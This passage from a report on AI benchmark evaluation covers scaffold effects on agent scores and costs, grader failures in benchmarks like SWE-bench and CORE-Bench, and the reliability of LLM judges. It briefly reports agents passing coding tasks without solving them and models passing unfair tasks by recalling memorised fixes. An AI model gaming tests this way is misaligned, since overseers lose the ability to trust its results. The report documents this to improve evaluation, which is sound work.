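| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI | 8.6 | 8.2 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Lau and colleagues, BankerToolBench | 2.7 | 1.1 | 81% | 9% | 10% |

The spread of model ability explains much of the disagreement. Across Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, the range of scaffold averages is always between 6 and 9 points, but the scaffold's share varies from 2% to 36%. The share is only 2% on Terminal-Bench 4 because the models differ so much in ability there, not because the scaffold matters much less. A share therefore can't be applied to a comparison of other models. The range in points is more useful, although it also depends on which scaffolds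 a study includes.

Studies find larger effects when they compare scaffolds that differ in what they let the model do. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold leaves out functions that most working agents have, and HAL's biggest gaps are between a specialist tool and a general one. By contrast, Dan and colleagues, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and Lau and colleagues mostly compared widely used agents that can all read files, edit them and run commands. Some score differences have little to do with an agent's design. In Li and colleagues' study, interrupted API connections cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs with PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and any resulting failures lowered PI's score.

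Score ceilings also hide differences between scaffolds. Suppose a better scaffold doubles a model's odds of solving a task. A model that starts at 50% rises by 17 points to 67%, but one that starts at 96% rises by only 2 points to 98%. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi's scores with Pi and OpenCode differ by only 1.7 points, but it left 26 tasks unsolved with one and 15 with the other. On the 51 hard tasks, Kimi's spread across scaffolds grows to 8 points and Inkling's to 22. Ceilings cannot explain the small effects in BankerToolBench, where scores were between 50 and 60.

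Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the kind of result that researchers analyse. Dan and colleagues report that the scaffold explains only 0.29% of the variance in their data, compared with 9% in the table above. Their figure refers to single outcomes, each recorded as solved or failed:

| Source of variance | Share of variance in single outcomes |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
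| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Remaining variation between runs | 65.0% |

Averaging over 642 tasks removes the differences between tasks and nearly all of the remaining variation, leaving 2.65 + 0.29 + 0.36 = 3.30%. The model accounts for 2.65/3.30, or 80%, of that, and the scaffold for 0.29/3.30, or 9%. The two sets of figures therefore agree. The scaffold's 0.29% measures how well it predicts success on a single task, and its 9% measures how much it contributes to differences on a leaderboard. The shares that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reported for tau-bench also refer to single outcomes.

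Averaging over models can also hide effects, as it did in Gringras's sycophancy results. Li and colleagues' scaffolds have similar averages across models on Terminal-Bench 4, even though Claude's score varies by 27 points between scaffolds.

### Differences in cost

Two scaffolds with similar scores can have very different costs. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DSH at $19.94. It made 2,560 calls in PI and 11,879 in DSH. Higher spending didn't reliably bring a higher score. Claude in PI cost $20.28 per task and scored 30.2%.

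In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, and its scores differed by 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold. The interaction between model and scaffold thus affects token use as well as accuracy.

Starace calculated the cost per correct answer, including money spent on wrong answers. On GAIA's level 2, this ranged from $0.23 for Gemini in planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet in planner-actor-rater, or $0.97 without the faulty runs. The cheapest combination was also the most accurate, at 86.0%. Using a cheaper model didn't always save money. In ReAct on level 1, Sonnet cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus $0.24, because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

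*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, with Qwen, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1,147,740 against 28,142). But OpenCode's count includes text re-read from cache, while Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out much of that text. Goose's total works out at fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which seems too few when the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every turn. The true ratio is therefore likely to be well below 40.

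OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens in the same way, so comparing them is safer. OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task than OpenHands with Qwen and 83% more with MiniMax. In BankerToolBench, by contrast, OpenHands was more expensive, at $2.32 per run versus $1.10 for OpenCode with GPT-5.2, and $2.60 versus $2.00 with Claude Opus 4.6. One possible reason, based on Lau and colleagues' logs, is that GPT-5.2 in OpenHands tended to write large scripts and then spend most of the run debugging them. A scaffold's relative cost may therefore depend on the model and the tasks.

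Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to ask how much scaffolds affect accuracy at a given price. They predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark, and found that adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the language model. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress.

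This analysis has the same limitation as HAL's accuracy gaps, because it mostly compares specialist scaffolds, each used on a single benchmark, with one particular generalist. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialists may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

HAL's prices are also inexact because its leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* ignores the savings from caching, where a provider charges less for text that the model has recently processed. Those savings differ between scaffolds. In Li and colleagues' study, 94% to 99% of openJiuwen's input came from the cache, compared with 49% to 77% for the other scaffolds. Ignoring caching would therefore overstate openJiuwen's cost relative to theirs.

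### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Starace's results contradicted the study's preregistered prediction that scaffold effects would shrink as models improve. The prediction would hold if more capable models coped better with poor scaffolds. On GAIA's level 1, with the faulty runs left out, the gap between scaffolds did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between the five models, but Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the others.

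Li and colleagues' results are also mixed. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scores across the four scaffolds. Models are ordered by their average on Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
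| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

On TUA-Bench, the stronger models were generally less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, the second-strongest model was the most sensitive and the weakest, DeepSeek, was the least. DeepSeek solved between two and six of the 63 tasks, so its score had little room to vary.

Other studies more clearly support the prediction that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, had by far the largest spread, although the other two scored near the ceiling and so had less room to vary. Li and colleagues cite the same pattern on Harness-Bench, a 2026 benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Fan and colleagues' smallest Nemotron model needed the full set of tools, while the largest did not.

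Sensitivity to the scaffold plausibly depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. When a model can solve almost all of the tasks, or almost none, the scaffold has little room to change its score. A stronger model may therefore become less sensitive on an old benchmark and remain sensitive on a new, harder one, as Opus did on GAIA's two levels. Difficulty can't be the only factor, though, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both solved about half of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in OpenHands, but their scores moved in opposite directions with PI.

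Training may account for some of these differences between models. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds. One model gained 0.6 points from this training in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 22.6 points in Codex. A poor score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore reflect a lack of practice with its tools as much as a lack of ability.

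## Grading by rules and tests, and how it fails

A comparison of models or scaffolds is only as reliable as the grader that marks each attempt. Most coding benchmarks and many question sets use a matching rule or a test suite as the grader, rather than a model. These graders can reject correct work or accept incorrect work, and either mistake becomes part of the model's published score.

### Matching an answer

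Exact match marks an output correct only if it is identical to the reference, character for character, so a stray space after "Paris" makes the answer wrong. Evaluators therefore normalise both strings first, removing differences that should not count. *EffGen* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For short answers, the grader ignores capital letters, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. For numbers, it removes commas, rounds to two decimal places and accepts any answer less than 0.01 from the reference.

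A looser matching rule can accept wrong answers. If a short answer still differs from the reference after normalisation, *EffGen*'s grader accepts it when the difference is at most two single-character edits. This allows for a misspelt name, but it would also accept 1918 when the reference is 1914.

A program can grade mathematical answers by comparing their values instead of their characters. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses Math-Verify, a tool that puts an answer into a standard format and parses it as a mathematical expression. A grader can then treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

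A program usually extracts an answer from a longer reply by searching for a pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) counts only letters that stand alone, because a looser pattern would read the first letter of "All" as option A. A strict pattern can miss an answer that is there. In *ABCD* (2026), extraction failures on MMLU-Pro were mainly due to formatting, such as a missing space.

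Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extraction rule can matter by applying three rules to the same saved replies. The replies were Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Extraction rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 54.59% |

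The third rule often took a number from the middle of the calculation, and the marker rule missed replies that gave the final value somewhere else. Taking the last number worked best here, but it would fail on a reply such as "18 eggs, enough for 3 days". Verma did not compare the rules with a checker that recognises equivalent answers, so the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when the program finds no answer in a reply. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) marked such replies wrong. They made up 1.5% of its 345,600 multiple-choice replies, and up to 4.2% for a single model. *ABCD* substitutes a random option, and *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) excludes the reply. Suppose a model answers ten-option questions, 4% of its replies are unreadable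 and 80% of the rest are correct. It would score 76.8% if the unreadable replies were marked wrong, 77.2% on average if they were replaced with random options, and 80% if they were excluded.

### Hidden test suites

Many different programs can fix the same bug, so coding benchmarks run tests on the code instead of comparing it with a reference. In SWE-bench and its successors, the tests, which the model never sees, come from the change that human programmers originally made to the project. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails.

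Tests often reject correct work because they check something that the instruction does not mention. Anthropic gives the example of a task to write a script where the instruction does not specify where to save it, but the tests check only one location. The instruction can also contradict the test. METR found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass, so a model that stopped at the stated score failed despite following the instruction.

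Tests can also miss much of the requested change. One SWE-Bench Pro task requires a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests written for one solution depend on its incidental choices, such as which functions exist and what inputs they take. They also cite a study of patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, which found that 7.8% failed other tests written by developers and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference fix. The 29.6% is not an error rate, because a patch can behave differently and still be correct.

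### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

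In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task, from the code checker Pylint, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A fix without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the algebra library SymPy. The task's tests cover all three bugs, but its description covers only one.

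The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones a model had struggled with. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models could pass unfair tasks because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate software version that introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the original fix for some tasks. A test with an unstated requirement can therefore reward memory of the original fix more than programming skill.

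OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgments, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%). The engineers were more likely to object that tests covered too little of the requested change. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

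### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2 after repairing 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and removing 89. AI agents helped find the defects. In the last round of audits, the agents and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, checking whether the flags were right.

For each rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix then wrote a solution from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues used the rewritten instruction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They counted each task once, under its main defect.

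| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction reveals part of the solution or tests | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| The tests check an unstated requirement | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | Mostly, incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
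| The grading software or container is faulty | Correct work can fail | 228 | 19 |
| Other | Various | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite. Some of these tasks may already have been producing correct grades.

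In a task from the security scanner Vuls, the hidden test checked a requirement that was missing from the instruction. The model had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. One application in the test was stored as `Sample.app` and had an unreadable display name, and the code had to report it as "Sample" to pass. But the original instruction was to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming spaces, so some agents reasonably reported "Sample.app" and failed. No configuration passed the original task. The new instruction was to use the folder name without the `.app` ending and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that Dan and colleagues then ran passed the same test.

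Faulty grading software can fail a patch before any test runs. In one task, every correct fix also updates a sample settings file. The hidden tests included their own edit to that file, and the grader could not apply it on top of the model's version. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The repaired grader restores such files before it adds the tests, and no run has failed this way since.

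Agents also sometimes passed without solving the task. Dan and colleagues regraded each patch in a clean environment, where these passes became failures. They also inspected the patches and logs, because a clean environment cannot expose every false pass.

On the 642 tasks in V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the lowest-scoring system listed, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. Each task has now been solved by at least one system. This is good evidence that the remaining tasks are possible, but weaker evidence of programming ability, because the original fixes were public before these models were trained.

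### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 also went through human and automated review before its release, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. AI agents collected user reports and logs and proposed repairs, and the maintainers decided which to accept. The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instruction. In one, the model had to speed up a database query, but the tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instruction. Twelve tasks no longer worked properly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Eight had faults in the environment. Some tasks had more than one defect.

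Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. The average pass rate on one task, which asks for a file that works in both C and Python, rose from 5% to 80% after a change to its tests. Five tasks like this accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across the 28 tasks. Some repairs lowered scores. On a document-formatting task, the grader had accepted wrong outputs because a broken setup left it without the reference it needed. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

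Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Because the 19 agents differ widely in ability, the correlation can be high even when close competitors change places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for example, rose three places. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and making them solvable did not help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

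The two repair teams disagreed about what to change when an instruction and a test conflict. Dan and colleagues changed only the instruction, because they thought weakening a test alters what the benchmark measures. They removed tasks whose tests were at fault. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the model what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. In the Vuls repair, for example, the new instruction specifies a detail that the model previously had to guess. But a test that accepts every reasonable answer is harder to write, because someone has to anticipate those answers.

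### How CORE-Bench came to be "solved"

Changes to the scaffold and the grading together more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. In November 2025, the HAL leaderboard listed the model at 42% with HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then got 78% by running it in Claude Code. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The HAL team marked eight tasks correct by hand and removed one that needed a dataset no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. In December, the team announced the result under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

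Many of the grading errors came from a rule meant to allow for small variations. The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times, and the grader accepted numbers within a 95% prediction interval:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the mean of the n runs, s is their standard deviation and t is 4.30 for three runs. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, so even a tiny rounding difference makes an answer count as wrong. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected 96.12 in one case because the expected answer was 96.124991….

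The new scaffold added 36 points, and the corrected grading added another 17. But the announcement gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's effect under accurate grading could have been larger or smaller than 36 points.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then used agents' logs to look for errors that had made the original benchmark too strict or too generous. They found 15 tasks with wrong reference answers, unclear questions, grading errors or impossible requirements. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the results of the task's paper. For one question, the agent only had to count certain rows in a data file.

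Such faults are hard to notice while agents are weak. When the benchmark was new, the best score was about 20%, and many agents failed while installing the software, before they produced any answer to grade.

Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, and the newer Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. These results still supported the conclusion that agents had nearly mastered this kind of task, but the gap between the two scaffolds for Opus 4.5 fell from 36 points to 8. Corrected grading may explain part of the drop, but the tasks and the model's reasoning settings had also changed.

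### What rules and tests can grade

Rules and tests are cheap and fast, and they usually give the same output the same grade every time. When a grade looks wrong, an engineer can trace it to a line of code. They work best when the instruction determines the answer, as with an option letter or a number. For multiple-choice answers, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* used exact match instead of an LLM judge after human checks showed that the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

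A program can also grade a task with many correct answers if it can check the properties those answers share. *EffGen* does this for the N-queens puzzle, in which the player places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The grader checks the board for attacks instead of comparing it with a stored solution.

Even then, someone has to read the failures, especially when scores are high. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions, those rejections account for few of the failures of a model that scores 20%, but they can account for most of the failures of a model that scores 94%. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

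Rules and tests cannot grade qualities that nobody has managed to express as a program. A test suite can show that code works, but Gorinova and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether the code fits the project's design, and a reviewer may still reject a patch that passes every test. A program can check whether a customer-service agent issued a refund, but not whether the agent explained the decision clearly. It can check a revenue figure in a research report, but not whether the report covers the important evidence or draws a sound conclusion from it.

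## How a model grades another model, and why it is used

To check whether an agent explained a refund clearly, an evaluator can use a human grader or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt, although some developers train models specifically for grading.

### From a prompt to a score

The judge receives a prompt containing the original question and the output to grade. It may also receive a reference answer, a list of criteria or the files that an agent produced. The prompt also describes what to look for and how to write the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a basic prompt of this kind. With this prompt, the judge considers qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, writes a short explanation and ends with a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. A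 program then finds the brackets and records the number.

A judge model sometimes returns no score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. Evaluators therefore need a rule for missing scores, just as they do for unreadable answers.

The evaluator turns the ratings into a score by averaging them or by counting how many reach a threshold. *BRIDGE* (2026) rates professional tasks from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or more as a success. Five outputs rated 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 would average 3.6 and have a success rate of 60%, or 20% if only a 5 counted as a success.

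When the judge compares two outputs, the result is a win, a loss or a tie. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 70% if it counts as a full win. Leaderboards with many models often convert such results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess to estimate players' strength from their games.

### Four forms of judging

| Form | Example prompt | Suitable tasks |
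|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | "Rate the clarity of this email to a customer from 1 to 5." | Scoring many outputs cheaply, or following one system over time |
| Pairwise | "Which of these two emails explains the decision better: A, B or neither?" | Work whose quality is easier to compare than to put on a scale |
| Reference-based | "The correct date is 14 March. Does the reply give the same date?" | Questions with one correct answer and many ways to word it |
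| Rubric | "Does the email state the amount of the refund? Answer yes or no." | Long work with many separate requirements |

Pointwise judging takes one call per output. Pairwise judging of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, which is 190 for 20 models, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, avoids this growth by comparing every model with the same baseline, so 20 models need only 20 comparisons per prompt. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the baseline answers as coming from a version of GPT-4.

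A judge model's scores for individual answers (pointwise grading) can conflict with its choices between two answers (pairwise grading). In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had models both score and compare them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons matched its own scores 68.5% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 32.5% of the time when all six came from one model. The rating scale may explain part of the mismatch, because two close answers can get the same score even if the judge prefers one in a direct comparison.

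A rubric divides one large judgment into many small ones. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had agents reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and graded the results on 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each paper's criteria form a tree. The judge grades only the criteria at the ends of the branches, and every branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. If an experiment with a weight of 2 meets half of its criteria and one with a weight of 1 meets them all, the score for the two together is

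(2 × 50% + 1 × 100%)/3 ≈ 67%

Other rubrics also have penalties. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests answers to questions about pancreatic cancer, subtracts penalty points from the points earned and divides the result by the maximum possible.

Model judges seem to work best with two possible verdicts. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric verdicts about research reports. All three matched the labels better when a criterion was either satisfied or not than when there was a third option. This is partly expected, since two options leave less room for disagreement.

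A judge's accuracy also depends on the quality of its criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. Expert criteria are slow to produce, however. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write and review with one of the original paper's authors.

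### The argument for LLM judges

The case for judges rests on four premises:

1. Much useful work has no single correct answer that a program could match.
2. Human grading is slow, costly and inconsistent.
3. Strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
4. Checking an answer against a reference can be easier than answering the question.

If these are all true, evaluators can use judges for most of the grading that they would otherwise give to people.

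Professional work is good evidence that matching rules are not enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. The outputs include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and expert graders often consider their structure, style and relevance as well as their correctness. Even exam questions can have several good answers. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, they had to discard more than half of the questions, often because the wording no longer identified a single answer.

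Programs can still grade parts of open-ended work. PaperBench runs each agent's code on a clean machine and gives the judge the results, so the judge does not have to infer from the code whether it works.

### The cost and consistency of human grading

One GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Grading one PaperBench submission took a person tens of hours, while a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66. Feng and colleagues estimate that their full set of 19,500 comparisons would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and about $82,000 with people, who would need 100 days. They calculated the human figures from published rates per token rather than by hiring people for the whole job, but the gap would remain large even if those figures were considerably wrong.

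Feng and colleagues also tested how consistent people are. Twenty graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, with a different student judging each order of a pair. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when they came from the same model. On the full set of questions, the corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.2% and 25.0%. This comparison favours Gemini because the human figures also include disagreement between students.

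Experts disagree as well. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This disagreement is a reason to look for alternatives to human grading, but it also makes human verdicts a less certain standard for testing AI judges.

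### How often judges agree with people

The claim that AI judges match people became widely known through Zheng and colleagues' study of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

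Those figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, so the 85% figure leaves out many of the hardest cases. It covers 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed 63% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%. The six models ranged from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, and without ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for those furthest apart.

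Later benchmarks made similar comparisons on harder or more specialised work. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 to check replies against criteria that physicians had also applied. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a judge to make the same comparisons as GDPval's experts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used a panel of three models to grade financial research reports. *BLUEX v2* (2026) graded written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared AI-generated research reports.

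| Study | Judge and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| HealthBench | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| *BLUEX v2* | 87.0–89.5% | 94.5% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |

The rows measure agreement in different ways, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. GDPval gives half credit when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie. A judge that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, so 65.7% is weaker agreement than it appears. The GPT-5-based judge also agreed less with the experts about outputs from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, for example because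 they required internet access. They still recommend human experts for GDPval.

*BLUEX v2* is the clearest exception to the claim that judges match people. Its two human graders agreed with each other on nearly every criterion, but the judge agreed with them much less often, mostly because it accepted answers they rejected. The sample had only 200 verdicts, but it shows that a judge can do worse than a person when the criteria are clear enough for people to agree.

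When people often disagree, even a perfect judge cannot agree with them very often. Suppose that one report in each pair is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Experts in *The Alien Space of Science* agreed with each other 58% of the time, which is the rate expected if each expert is right with probability p = 0.7, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A perfect judge would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, so the judge's observed 68% is close to the maximum. But the study had only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate is 54% to 80%.

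Rubric benchmarks often report an F1 score instead of simple agreement. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that a person also passed with the share of the person's passes that the judge also passed. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for passes and failures, so a judge cannot do well by passing everything. HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark has 48,562 unique criteria, but the physicians' verdicts cover only 34. The validation therefore gives little direct evidence about the rest.

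Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's judges on five partial replications that people had graded. Random verdicts scored 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73 and o3-mini 0.83. The larger model o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. The researchers call the o3-mini judge a reasonable stand-in for a person, though less accurate than an expert.

A judge can make many mistakes on single criteria and still rank whole outputs fairly well, because some of the mistakes cancel out. In *DRBench Pro*, final scores for 72 research reports had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the average ratings of three experts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.54 on business cases, although agreement among its human graders was not much higher. Mistakes that consistently favour one model do not cancel out, however many outputs the judge grades.

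### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it has the correct answer. In their method, answer matching, a second model decides whether a free-form answer means the same as the correct one. They first tested it on the hard mathematics problems where multiple choice had agreed poorly with a program's check of free-form answers. The table compares the grading methods on the same chance-corrected scale, Scott's pi, where 1 means perfect agreement.

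| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters was much better at grading answers when it had a reference answer than a model with 671 billion parameters was without one. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than working out whether the answer is right.

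Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 replies from four frontier models on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to have one answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that judged replies by matching them to a reference answer agreed with a human grader nearly as well as another human did. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

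The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so these results do not show that the references were correct. If a reference is wrong, a person and a model can agree and both give the wrong grade. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once.

Answer matching need not cost more than multiple choice. The models under test wrote shorter replies when they had no options to consider, which roughly offset the cost of the extra grading call. Removing the options also lowered scores on the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions by more than 20 points, to about 60% for the best models in the study, which left more room for improvement. It also changed the ranking of several models.

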